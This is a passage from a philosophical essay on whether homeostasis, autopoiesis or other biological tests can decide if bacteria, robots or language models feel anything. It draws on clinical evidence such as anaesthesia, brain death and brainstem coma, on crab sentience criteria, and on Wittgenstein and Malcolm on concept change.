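Godfrey-Smith had made his own biological case some years earlier in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, which describes what happens inside a cell at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell's working parts face forces much stronger than any they can exert. They work by nudging this random motion in useful directions. He calls the motion a molecular storm, a phrase from the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann, who argues that spontaneous, self-running activity of this kind is possible only at about this scale.

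Godfrey-Smith uses the storm to challenge a thought experiment by Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around in it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that an enlarged cell would look nothing like a mill, so intuitions about cogs are a poor guide to what living matter can do. This narrows the gap between matter and mind, but he accepts that explaining perception would still require looking above the level of the single cell.

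He also argues that a bacterium's sensing and responding are more than computation, because they serve to keep the bacterium alive. He thinks the same logical operations "with no metabolic point to them" would be a different kind of process.

In *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness*, published on 2 October 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considered Godfrey-Smith's view as an argument for a test by which anything without metabolism feels nothing. He commented that Godfrey-Smith suggests metabolism *might* be necessary for consciousness but gives little positive argument that it is. Godfrey-Smith replied on X that his aim had been closer to identifying what, in humans and other animals, might help us to "get a grip on" experience, and Schwitzgebel added the reply to his post the next day.

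An explanation of this sort doesn't amount to a test. An account of how feathers help birds fly can be correct even though bats fly without them. Godfrey-Smith argues that computers are much less likely to share the mental states of humans than philosophers have commonly supposed. But his paper doesn't provide the premise that nothing can feel without metabolism, so anyone who uses that premise has to defend it separately.

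### Heylighen on language models

Francis Heylighen, who works on self-organising systems, is much more confident in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (2026). He argues that an organism has to keep obtaining energy, repairing damage and countering threats, or it dies. Some states are therefore good for it and others bad, and feelings are the internal signals of how well it is maintaining itself. In his view, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, doesn't maintain itself in this way. It computes when someone gives it a prompt and otherwise does nothing, like a hammer lying on a table. If it outputs "I don't want to be switched off", it is repeating a pattern from the human writing in its training data.

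The comparison with the hammer mixes two differences between the model and a living thing. The first is that the model is idle between prompts. This can't matter very much, because a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can survive years of drought by almost stopping its metabolism. A programmer could also remove this difference by continuously feeding the model's output back to it. The second difference is that the model doesn't make or repair any of the hardware it runs on. Constant running wouldn't change that, so the argument depends mostly on the second difference.

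Heylighen proposes a simple test of whether an AI system has goals of its own, which is whether it tries to maintain itself. He reasons that a sentient system has something at stake, so it should react to threats in a way that a mere calculating device would not. By his own account, an AI model's protests can't count as such a reaction. Other kinds of behaviour aren't decisive either. When a disk fails in an ordinary storage array, the array can rebuild the lost data on a spare disk, and few people would take that as evidence of sentience.

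Heylighen's claim also gets stronger as his argument proceeds. He first says that sentience *requires* self-maintenance, and later that feelings *are* the signals of success and failure in self-maintenance. Bacteria have such signals, so if the later claim is right, bacteria feel. Heylighen ties feeling in animals to their nervous systems, and he says consciousness also requires a brain that maintains a working memory. Self-production is therefore not his whole test, although he gives its absence as the reason language models aren't sentient.

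### A robot that replaces its own parts

So far the argument has assumed that ordinary machines can't be autopoietic. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot meant to be autopoietic. The robot runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, scans it on delivery to check that it fits, releases the damaged part and installs the new one. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives.

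A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings. Sensors inside detect light coming through cracks, and the robot replaces damaged sections. Schwitzgebel adds hostile suppliers who send parts that look right but would ruin the machine, so it has to get better at spotting fakes. To answer a possible objection that organisms renew themselves continually, not just when something breaks, he puts the robot in an acidic environment that eats away at its shell, so it has to keep coating the shell with lacquer from a refillable bag.

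Every part of this is conceivable with familiar engineering. The robot is precarious and adaptive, and it maintains a boundary. Its weak point is closure. A leg helps the robot reach the light that powers its arm, and the arm replaces the leg, but an outside factory makes the replacement legs.

In his published reply to Schwitzgebel, Seth objected that the robot depends on its environment for ready-made components. If a robot could make its components from generic materials, Seth would be willing to call it autopoietic, but he says it would then be "considerably closer to a living system than any existing computer or robot". The reply is consistent with his article, which says that conscious AI would have to be living AI and that life needn't be based on carbon. It also makes a counterexample hard to build, because a robot would have to make its own components to be autopoietic enough, and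 it would then count as nearly alive.

Schwitzgebel answers that people import components too, since humans can't make certain vitamins and amino acids and have to get them from food. The robot also does a little manufacturing if its new leg comes in three pieces that it has to join. He concludes that the difference is one of degree, along a spectrum of "biologicity". At one end are systems that maintain themselves in a very limited way, and at the other are systems that build themselves at many levels, down to their own chemicals. He calls those in between semi-biological. He agrees with Seth that a machine at the self-building end might deserve to be called biological.

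The comparison with vitamins is only partly fair, because a cell can build an amino acid into thousands of different proteins, while a processor arrives as a finished part. A transplanted kidney is a closer match because it also arrives finished. But the patient's body then feeds the kidney, and the kidney's cells keep renewing themselves, whereas the robot's new leg wears out. This difference is large, though it could still be one of degree, since an engineer could give the robot legs that it partly rebuilds.

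A reader of Schwitzgebel's original post suggested another way to defend the link with biology. Cells make and maintain *cells*, whereas a self-maintaining robot would maintain a robot, so it wouldn't be doing the same thing in a different material. The reader acknowledged that this is a reason to think the robot's experience would be radically unlike ours, but not a reason to think it would have none.

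A looser standard may let in ordinary computers. Schwitzgebel gives the example of his desktop computer, which draws power to keep itself in working order, checks itself for errors, updates its software and repels viruses. It even obtains new parts indirectly, by getting him to install them. He says one could make a case that it is already minimally autopoietic. If so, the test has the same problem as homeostasis, which a thermostat satisfies, and almost everyone who wanted a biological test would want a stricter one.

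### What a matter of degree can decide

A test can be useful even if the property it measures comes in degrees. Baldness comes in degrees, and people still agree about the clear cases. If feeling requires a substantial amount of self-production, then hammers, vacuum cleaners and language models all fall well short, even if nobody knows exactly where the line is. People would want a line for cases like the robot.

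Self-production doesn't work as a graded measure of feeling, which would have avoided the need for a dividing line. *E. coli* can grow on sugar and a few mineral salts, from which it makes all twenty standard amino acids, while an adult human has to get nine of them from food. A lettuce needs only light, air, water and minerals. If feeling increased with the ability to build oneself from simple materials, both would feel more than a human does. Seth's hypothesis avoids this problem because it treats life as a requirement for consciousness, not as a measure of how much consciousness there is.

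A test that requires self-production for sentience must set a minimum level, which can't be higher than the level found in anything that clearly feels. A patient in intensive care may rely on a ventilator to breathe, a dialysis machine to clean the blood and a tube for food, and still be in pain. The patient's cells still make their own proteins and membranes, so someone could set the minimum at this cellular self-production, which would include the patient and exclude Schwitzgebel's robot. But the patient's pain doesn't rule out a lower minimum, which the robot might meet.

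Schwitzgebel notes that requiring a middling degree of self-production might give intuitively right results for AI, but that the requirement lacks a rigorous defence. This is a serious gap because if someone draws the line to match what people already believe about robots, the test can't then be used to confirm or correct those beliefs.

There may be no single scale on which to draw the line. López-Díaz and Gershenson rank forms of organisation by which relations they retain, but some pairs can't be ranked because each retains a relation the other lacks. For example, one robot might make its own shell but not its processors, while another makes its processors but not its shell. Deciding which is closer to being alive would require some way to weigh a shell against a processor. Deciding which is closer to feeling would require a theory of what self-production contributes to feeling.

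## What passing a biological test shows about feeling

Like Heylighen, other theorists argue from self-maintenance to feeling. Their argument comes from the enactive approach, a school of thought that grew out of the theory of autopoiesis. They reason that if some conditions are good for an organism and others bad, and the organism responds to the difference, then it feels that difference. If they are right, there is reason to think that whatever passes a test for self-production also feels something.

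### From value to feeling

A swimming bacterium samples the chemicals around it. While the level of a nutrient rises, the bacterium keeps swimming in a straight line. When the level falls, it tumbles at random until it is heading toward more of the nutrient. The nutrient is good for the bacterium whatever an observer thinks, and the bacterium acts accordingly. Enactive theorists call this "sense-making", and Thompson, who helped develop the approach, accepts that bacteria do it.

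The argument from sense-making to feeling also assumes that nothing can respond to good and bad in this way without having pleasant or unpleasant states. Thompson identifies this premise as the problem and considers two ways to support it. First, the concept of sense-making might already include feeling, but he finds no such connection, since someone can describe the swimming in full and deny, without contradiction, that the bacterium enjoys anything. Second, feeling might best explain the swimming, but a comparison between the present level of a chemical and its level a few seconds ago already explains when the bacterium tumbles, and adding pleasure doesn't improve the prediction. Thompson concludes that an organism's response to value doesn't show that it feels that value.

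Others have inferred feeling from biological organization without justifying the inference. The biologist Lynn Margulis, writing with Dorion Sagan, held that every autopoietic cell is conscious, and explained consciousness as awareness of the outside world. Thompson points out that if awareness means responding to the world, we still need a reason to think the response is felt. If it means feeling, Margulis and Sagan have stated a conviction without arguing for it. Varela said in 1987 that an amoeba distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't and that "in that sense, there is sentience", but in the same remark he denied that it was conscious of pain or pleasure.

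The premise also seems too broad. Thompson notes that immune systems and insect colonies are candidates for autonomous systems in the enactive sense, although people don't think of them as sentient individuals. If sense-making were enough for feeling, a person's immune system might have unpleasant feelings of its own during an infection, separate from the person's.

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) tries to close the gap by proposing that feeling is a certain kind of movement relative to the states in which a self-sustaining system ends, which roughly means its death. Physics fixes those states, so a designer can't simply choose them. The paper illustrates the hypothesis with a model body that has an energy reserve, tissue and receptors. The body's response to a signal counts as felt if the body works out the strength of the response from its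 own reserve, and as unfelt if something outside the body sets that same strength. This clearly separates organisms from language models. But the simulation would run in the same way if both responses were unfelt, so it can't support the labels.

The bacterium may have something short of feeling, which *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) calls "proto-valence". A state has proto-valence when it would be pleasant or unpleasant if its subject were conscious. The paper recommends looking for valence separately from consciousness, because a being without any valenced states can't be sentient, whether or not it is conscious. It compares this to denying that sharks experience colour, which we can do without deciding whether they are conscious at all.

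### A good of one's own

In a commentary on Seth's article, Cao, Gottlieb and Moore (2026) argue that consciousness requires "having your own good". According to Schwitzgebel's summary in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness*, they require evaluative states that are internalised and integrated. This is more demanding than regulation, since a thermostat regulates temperature to a target set by whoever turned the dial.

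Schwitzgebel finds the view attractive but doubts both that it excludes machines and that it is true. A robot that has to handle complicated situations outdoors might correct its departures from a goal, represent those corrections explicitly and weigh many factors together, which looks much like having integrated evaluations. He also asks why consciousness should require *valuing* something instead of merely registering it. He grants that it might, but thinks this would be hard to defend rigorously.

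The phrase "a good of one's own" can mean two things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, accept that growing is in a sense good for a plant in itself, but they don't think it follows that plants have wellbeing. They say that all major theories of wellbeing make it depend partly on a mental life. In the sense that applies to plants, a botanist can check whether a lettuce is getting what is good for it, but the result doesn't show whether the lettuce feels anything. If the phrase means that things matter to the lettuce from its own point of view, the botanist would need to know whether it has a point of view before starting the test.

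### Cells, plants and animals

Some biologists think that every living thing feels. *The CBC theory and its entailments* (Reber, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes the "cellular basis of consciousness" (CBC) theory, which holds that life and sentience always occur together, and that all organisms are conscious and self-aware and have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue that without feeling, the first cells could have behaved only in fixed, reflex-like ways, and so would not have survived in a changing environment.

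Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, reject the idea that behaviour must be either a rigid reflex or conscious. They point out that cells can adjust their physiology in complex ways without consciousness, and that having a receptor for a chemical is not the same as consciously perceiving it. Differences in behaviour between individual cells don't require consciousness either. Critics cited in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria* attribute them to random differences in how much of each protein the cells contain. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, conclude that the arguments for cell consciousness either lack evidence or conflict with established facts.

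The most testable argument for feeling in cells involves anaesthetics. Drugs that make people unconscious also stop paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, from responding to their surroundings. If these drugs always worked by removing feeling, this would be evidence that paramecia can feel. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so they could stop a paramecium from responding even if it never felt anything.

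The theory also has to explain what happens to the feelings of the trillions of cells in a human body. According to Thompson, Reber and Baluška answer that each cell keeps its own sentience and contributes to that of the whole person, who doesn't experience the individual cells' states. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without noticing the sound of each wave. If they are right, a doctor who found that a body's cells were sentient would still not know whether the *patient* felt anything.

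The main objection to plant sentience is that plants have no nervous system. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* replies that they have something that does the same job. It cites experiments in which J. C. Bose found that the phloem, the tissue that carries sugars, conducts electrical signals at roughly 12 to 40 centimetres per second, mostly in one direction, and tires when stimulated repeatedly. These are real similarities to a nerve, but heart muscle also conducts electrical signals from cell to cell, and few people suppose that the heart feels anything on its own. *Plant emotion revisited* (2026) makes the more modest proposal that plants have emotional processes that need not be conscious, which would give them proto-valence at most.

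None of this shows that only animals feel. Thompson once restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems, but in 2022 he reviewed his reasons and found none of them compelling. Bacteria, paramecia and plant cells are also electrically excitable, so that property can't restrict sentience to animals. Large networks of neurons produce patterns of activity that change with sleep and waking, but it is an open question whether all feeling requires them. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that humans unconsciously do many of the things bacteria do, such as evaluating stimuli. Thompson answers that a person who adjusts their balance unconsciously is still a conscious being, so such examples don't show what a bacterium's life as a whole is like.

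Godfrey-Smith takes a fairly generous view of which animals feel, and in *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023) he argued that experience is widely distributed, but he decided against bacteria. In a passage Thompson quotes, he explains that when you look at what they do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson says he has no difficulty seeing feeling there, and that his perception of life changed completely when Margulis showed him her films of microbes. Their disagreement is about how bacteria seem, not how they work, so apparent sentience doesn't settle this case either.

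### Checking a test without a yardstick

A manufacturer can check a pregnancy test by waiting to see who has a baby, but no later event will show whether a bacterium that passes a test for sentience feels anything. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) presents this as the toughest challenge for any test of consciousness, because researchers have no independent way of finding out who is conscious, and if they had one they wouldn't need the test.

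A test's sensitivity is the proportion of conscious beings that pass, and its specificity is the proportion of unconscious ones that fail. A test can score high on one and low on the other. One test asks patients who can't move to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and looks for the brain activity that healthy people produce when they do so. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, gave tests of this kind to 241 brain-injured patients who made no visible response to commands, and 60 passed. A pass is good evidence that the patient is conscious. But only 43 of the 112 patients who did visibly follow commands passed, so failing is very weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

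Bayne and colleagues propose starting with people who can say whether they are conscious, and finding which tests agree with those reports and with one another. Researchers would then apply those tests to similar groups, such as infants or patients with brain injuries, then to animals, and finally to machines. At each stage they could revise their confidence in the tests, including as applied to earlier groups. Bayne and colleagues compare this to thermometers, which people first judged by whether they agreed with touch and later used to correct touch.

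Brain researchers have tested for consciousness with the perturbational complexity index. They give the brain a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the electrical response. A response that spreads widely and differs from place to place scores high, while one that is brief and local or the same everywhere scores low. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto et al., 2016) calibrated the index on 150 people who could report, at the time or on waking, whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones without error. The study then tested patients who showed faint but definite signs of awareness, and 36 of 38 scored above the threshold, as did 9 of 43 patients who showed no signs.

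Those nine may have been conscious, or the index may be less reliable in damaged brains. A different test can help to decide, since two different tests are less likely to make the same mistake. The reasoning is still somewhat circular, as Thompson observes of theories of consciousness generally. We need a tested theory to know how widespread feeling is, but to test a theory we have to assume something about how widespread feeling is. Bayne and colleagues think this circularity is harmless if researchers keep correcting both the theory and the assumption. Correcting them gets harder far from the human case. They point out that an octopus is closer to us than a newborn baby is by some measures and further away by others, so even the order in which to proceed isn't obvious.

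Researchers can also try biological tests on people first. Suppose a researcher checks 100 waking people and 100 people under deep anaesthesia for homeostasis, and all 200 pass. The test has a sensitivity of 100%, because every waking person passed, but a specificity of zero, because every unconscious person did too. Bayne and colleagues say that a test of consciousness shouldn't primarily look for self-regulation, although they would accept a related capacity as an indirect sign if it rose and fell with consciousness. Hospitals provide a good deal of evidence on whether self-regulation rises and falls in this way.

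### Regulation without feeling

Anaesthesia weakens homeostasis without abolishing it. An awake person's body starts to sweat or conserve heat when its core temperature changes by a few tenths of a degree. Under general anaesthesia, the range of temperatures that triggers no response widens to about 2 to 4 °C, according to Sessler's review *Temperature Monitoring and Perioperative Thermoregulation* (2008), but the body still responds at the edges of that range. The kidneys keep filtering blood, and cells keep making proteins.

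Many people with spinal cord injuries high in the back or neck regulate their temperature badly because they can't shiver or sweat over most of the body, yet they are wide awake. This is a problem for any suggestion that feeling fades *because* regulation weakens.

A surgical patient who lies still isn't always unconscious. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders and colleagues (2017) tightened a cuff around one forearm of each of 260 patients before giving the drug that paralyses the muscles, so that the hand could still move. Twelve patients squeezed when asked, and five of them signalled that they were in pain. An anaesthetised person is therefore a good example of regulation without feeling only when the anaesthesia is deep enough.

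Brain death gives a more lasting example. A person is brain-dead when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, and doctors used to expect the rest of the body to fail within days. The neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which the body had survived for at least a week. *Chronic "brain death"* (1998) analyzes the 56 with enough information. At first, half of the remaining bodies were lost every two to three months, but losses slowed after a year. Unstable circulation tended to settle with time, and some patients went home on ventilators. The longest survivor, who had contracted meningitis at age four, had been brain-dead for more than 14 years.

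Critics questioned whether doctors had diagnosed brain death correctly in every case, but there is little doubt about the longest case of survival. After the boy's body failed, Repertinger and colleagues (2006) reported in *Long Survival Following Bacterial Meningitis-Associated Brain Destruction* that his brain had become a calcified shell with no recognisable nerve tissue. For about 20 years, his heart had beaten by its natural pacemaker, his wounds had healed and he had grown, while a machine moved air through his lungs and people fed him. This is strong evidence that a human body can regulate and produce itself without anyone feeling anything.

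### Feeling when a machine does the regulating

Conversely, a patient whose kidneys have failed has lost one of the body's main regulators but still feels thirst, cramp and boredom. Healthy kidneys adjust the blood continuously, whereas a dialysis patient typically spends about four hours on the machine three times a week, and fluid and potassium build up between sessions.

Breathing allows a neater experiment, because a researcher can change what the ventilator does. Banzett and colleagues (1989), in *"Air hunger" arising from increased PCO2 in mechanically ventilated quadriplegics*, studied four people who could not breathe for themselves because of injuries at the top of the spinal cord. The researchers kept the ventilator's rate and volume constant and raised the level of carbon dioxide. The patients felt an urgent need for air, although they could not have used their own muscles to get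 any.

This is a problem for the idea that we feel a need when we have to act to meet it, but it fits a weaker version. For most of human history, someone who felt short of air could do something about it, and the patients' brains still monitor carbon dioxide even though a machine now corrects it. The experiment separates feeling a need from controlling it, but not from detecting it.

People with pure autonomic failure lose much of the automatic control of their bodily functions. The nerves that tighten blood vessels degenerate, so blood pressure can drop sharply when they stand up, and they may faint. They remain conscious while lying down and can describe the dizziness that comes before a faint. Some theories of emotion give an important role to signals from automatic bodily reactions. Heims and colleagues (2004) therefore tested patients with this disease and reached the conclusion in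 their paper's title, *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*.

In all these patients, cells still control their own acidity and salt levels, and most organs work. The cases therefore show that feeling can survive the loss of any of several major regulators, but they can't show that it would survive the loss of them all, because a patient who lost them all would die.

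### What brainstem injuries show

Damasio has the best clinical evidence for a link between feeling and the regulation of the body. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, receives signals from the heart, lungs and other organs and helps to control them. Damasio told Nautilus that every patient he and his colleagues had investigated who had completely lost consciousness had damage to the brainstem and not to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

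*Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma* (Parvizi and Damasio, 2003) compared nine patients who were in a coma after a brainstem stroke with 38 who had had brainstem strokes but were not in a coma. In the coma patients, the damage was in the middle or upper brainstem and affected the tegmentum, which lies towards the back. Damage at the front of the same region can instead cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious but can move little except the eyes. *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer and colleagues, 2016) narrowed the location to one small area, which was damaged in 10 of 12 patients with coma and in only one of 24 without it.

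As Eagleman explains it, Damasio thinks signals from inside the body first arrive and are coordinated in this part of the brainstem, so destroying it destroys the feelings on which consciousness depends. However, the same area also contains cells that keep the rest of the brain awake, so destroying it could end consciousness even if feelings arise elsewhere. Damasio accepts, in the same interview, that sufficiently extensive damage to the cortex also impairs consciousness.

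Even on his interpretation, the strokes link consciousness to a brain region that handles information about the body. Both studies compared the location of the damage, not how well each patient's body regulated itself. The liver and kidneys may work perfectly even in a coma patient. The evidence therefore supports Damasio's requirement that a nervous system represent the body's state much more than it supports homeostasis as a test.

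### Having the capacity to feel

A defender of the biological tests can reply that sentience is a *capacity*. A sleeping dog is still sentient, and so is an anaesthetised patient. If homeostasis or self-production is a sign of the capacity to feel, it doesn't matter that both continue while a patient feels nothing. Bayne and colleagues also distinguish having the capacity for consciousness from being conscious now, and they chose to concentrate on tests for the latter.

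The reply works for anaesthesia, because the patient's brain is intact and the drug will wear off. The patient may be reporting pain within an hour or so. It also works for some comas, since some patients wake up. In this respect, the calibration with 200 people unfairly counted against homeostasis as a test, because all 200 had the capacity to feel.

It doesn't account for brain death. A body whose brain has become a calcified shell can't feel and never will, and no drug is suppressing feeling. A defender could say that the body doesn't really regulate itself because it depends on a ventilator, but so did the four people who reported air hunger. A defender could also say that the test applies only to bodies with a working brain. That is reasonable, but it makes the brain, rather than homeostasis, the evidence for feeling. Or they could follow Reber and Baluška and say that the body's cells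 still feel. The test would then stand, but it wouldn't tell us whether the person felt anything, which is what most people wanted to know.

Seth claims only that feeling requires life, so brain death is not an objection to his view. Patients who depend on machines don't refute it either, because they are alive.

### What researchers look for in animals

People who have to decide whether an animal can suffer rarely check it for homeostasis or autopoiesis. All animals have both, so the result would be the same for a sponge and a chimpanzee. In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), Crump and colleagues set out eight criteria for pain, the first three of which concern the nervous system:

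1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change its response to injury.
5. It trades off the avoidance of harm against other things it wants.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending the wounded part.
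7. It learns to associate harmful events with other things, beyond merely getting used to them.
8. It seeks out painkillers when it is injured.

The review concluded with high or very high confidence that true crabs meet five of the eight criteria, which it counted as strong evidence of sentience. Lobsters, crayfish and hermit crabs met three. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, showed a trade-off by giving hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a type of shell they liked less than one they preferred. A simple reflex would have made them leave both equally often.

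Ginsburg and Jablonka propose a single sign of sentience, unlimited associative learning. An animal has it if it can learn what a new combination of sights or smells predicts, even when the outcome is delayed, then build further associations on that one and revise them when things change. They think most vertebrates can do this, along with octopuses, honey bees and fruit flies, and that some simpler invertebrates can't. Thompson stresses that the sign works in only one direction. An animal without it may still feel, since nobody has shown that pain requires such sophisticated learning.

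Crump and colleagues treat each of these criteria as raising confidence that an animal is sentient, not as a definition of sentience. The criteria stay close to the way people ordinarily recognise pain. Someone who sees a dog nursing its paw and concludes that it hurts is using a rough version of the sixth criterion. Researchers have added controls, such as checking whether an anaesthetic stops the behaviour, and have looked inside the animal for the necessary neural connections. These tests judge apparent sentience more carefully, and the anatomy counts as evidence because it resembles that of creatures people already believed could feel.

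Behavioural criteria are much less reliable for machines than for crabs, because a machine may have been trained to look hurt and a crab has not. Command-following is good evidence of consciousness in a human patient, but Bayne and colleagues warn that it may not be in an AI system. A chatbot's complaints raise the same difficulty. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) looks for functional valence, meaning states that affect thought and behaviour as good and bad feelings do. On one view it describes, such states are necessary for sentience but not sufficient, because the system must also consciously experience them. Finding them in a chatbot would make it a more serious candidate for sentience but would not show that it feels.

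### Scoring the cases

The table scores eight cases on homeostasis, self-production and apparent sentience. The last column gives the usual judgement about whether each one feels anything, since there is nothing else to compare the scores with. That judgement is fairly secure for the first three rows and the thermostat, but much less so for the others. The entry for Schwitzgebel's self-repairing robot is based on the robot doing everything he describes.

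| Case | Homeostasis | Self-production | Apparent sentience | Usual judgement about feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Feels |
| Deeply anaesthetised human | Yes, less precisely | Yes | No | Doesn't feel now, but has the capacity |
| Brain-dead body on a ventilator | Largely, with support | Yes | No, apart from some reflexes | Doesn't feel and has lost the capacity |
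| Crab | Yes | Yes | Yes, on close study | Probably feels |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Not to most observers | Probably doesn't feel, but some biologists disagree |
| Thermostat | Only in the loose sense, since it regulates a room | No | No | Doesn't feel |
| Schwitzgebel's robot | Yes, for its charge and working parts | Partly, with parts made elsewhere | Partly, since it avoids damage and repairs itself | Unsettled |
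| Chatbot | No | No | Yes, in what it writes | Disputed |

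## The objection that a biological test replaces the concept

If the test for sentience is whether something regulates and produces itself, a bacterium passes, though it doesn't seem to most people to feel anything, and a chatbot fails, though it can write that it is afraid. According to the meaning-change objection, anyone who accepts both results is no longer talking about feeling.

### The argument and where it applies

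The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People introduced words such as "feels" and "sentient" for things that seem to feel.
2. What people go by when they apply a word is part of its meaning.
3. A biological test goes by something else, such as homeostasis or self-production.
4. So a biological test applies a different concept under the old word.

Suppose a biologist says that yeast is sentient because it regulates and repairs itself. Bakers kill yeast whenever they bake bread, and they don't worry about hurting it. If the objection is right, the biologist hasn't shown that they are mistaken, because they never denied that yeast regulates and repairs itself. Suppose also that a robot flinches, nurses its damaged arm and begs people to stop hitting it, and an engineer says it can't be in pain because it has no metabolism. By the same argument, the engineer has only told us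 that the robot has no metabolism, which nobody disputed.

People can easily apply this objection to one case and forget the other. Someone who rejects talk of sentient cells as a play on words may still dismiss the robot because it isn't alive, and someone who defends the robot may still accept that cells are sentient because they are alive. In both cases, the objection shows only that the biological fact doesn't settle by itself whether the yeast or the robot feels anything.

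### Criteria and symptoms

The objection draws on section 281 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where an imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein means that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein replies that we can say something has sensations, or is conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like) a living human being".

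This allows for pain that nobody can see. *'Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …'* (2024) explains that the remark ties pain to the *possibility* of pain-behaviour, where "possible" means only that such behaviour makes sense. A surgical patient paralysed with curare can't wince but may still be in pain, and we understand what it would mean for the patient to show that pain.

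The resemblance can also extend to animals with bodies very unlike ours. *'Only of a Living Human Being'* (2021) describes a television programme in which a giant squid was under threat, and the chapter's author immediately saw fear in the squid's response. Far fewer people see fear in a bacterium than in a squid.

The second premise comes from the *Blue Book*, notes that Wittgenstein dictated to students in the 1930s and that the Wittgenstein Project publishes online. He says we can answer "How do you know?" by giving a **criterion**, which settles by definition that a word applies, or a **symptom**, which experience has shown to accompany the criterion. His example is angina, in the old sense of a throat infection. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, finding the bacillus is the criterion. An inflamed throat is a symptom, and the claim that everyone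 with an inflamed throat has angina is a hypothesis that a doctor could refute.

Wittgenstein illustrates the distinction between criteria and symptoms with toothache. We learn the word from people who do things like holding their cheek. If someone noticed that a red patch always appeared on the cheek in these cases, they could diagnose toothache from the patch, but they would have to justify the diagnosis by saying that the patch had always accompanied the familiar behaviour. If asked why holding one's cheek indicates toothache, they would soon have no more evidence to give and could only appeal to a convention about how we use the word. On this view, homeostasis is at best like the red patch. It could become a sign of feeling only after someone had found it in creatures that showed feeling in the ordinary way.

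The angina example poses a problem for the objection, however. People had sore throats long before anyone had seen a bacillus, yet in the example the bacillus is the criterion and the sore throat is only a symptom. Wittgenstein says that we are easily persuaded to define a word by what used to be a symptom, and that doctors use the names of diseases without deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms. He didn't think this was necessarily a fault. So a word's criterion can move from appearances to biology without causing confusion.

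### Dreaming and rapid eye movements

The closest precedent is a dispute about dreams. In the early 1950s, researchers discovered that sleepers have periods when their eyes move rapidly, now called rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman then woke people from REM sleep and from other sleep and asked what they had been dreaming. They published the results in *The relation of eye movements during sleep to dream activity* (1957), subtitled "An objective method for the study of dreaming".

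Simply Psychology's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)* reports that people recalled a dream after 152 of 191 awakenings from REM sleep (80%) but only 11 of 160 from non-REM sleep (7%). At these rates, if a laboratory woke people equally often from each, about 92% of the dreams they recalled would come from REM sleep. The results seemed to show that a researcher could tell from a chart when someone was dreaming and for how long.

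Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, attacked this conclusion in his book *Dreaming* (1959). He held that people get the concept of dreaming from the practice of telling dreams after waking, and that a sincere report is the only criterion for having dreamed. According to Dearden's thesis on the book, also titled *Dreaming*, Malcolm reasoned that if each of us learned the word "dream" by noticing an inner state, nobody could establish that two people meant the same state by it, or that one person meant the same state each time.

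The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* quotes Malcolm's conclusion that researchers who used eye movements to determine when dreams happen were making "radical conceptual changes". He allowed that people might find it natural to adopt the new convention, but pointed out that someone would then have to tell sleepers when they woke whether they had dreamed. Under that convention, a woman might wake from sleep without these eye movements, describe a long dream about her mother, and be told by a technician that she hadn't had one.

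He also held a more extreme view, that dreams are not experiences during sleep. One can reject that and still think that a physiological criterion would change the concept. His reliance on reports also led him to the strange conclusion that it is "not quite serious" to say that a twitching dog is dreaming, since the dog won't tell us a dream when it wakes. The case for a behavioural criterion is stronger with pain, because people are serious when they say that a yelping dog is in pain.

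Hilary Putnam replied to Malcolm in "Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'" (1962), arguing that a new way of detecting something needn't change the meaning of its name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* describes his main example, multiple sclerosis. The disease is hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of other diseases and patients usually don't have all of them. Some neurologists suspected that a virus caused it. On Malcolm's account, if doctors learned to identify the disease by its virus, the name "multiple sclerosis" would change its meaning. Putnam thought the doctors would still be talking about the same disease but would know more about it.

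He also denied that the meaning of the word "dream" ties dreams to waking reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) quotes him as saying that a dictionary-maker would see that a pediatrician has to be a doctor, but would miss the supposedly "logical" link between dreams and waking impressions.

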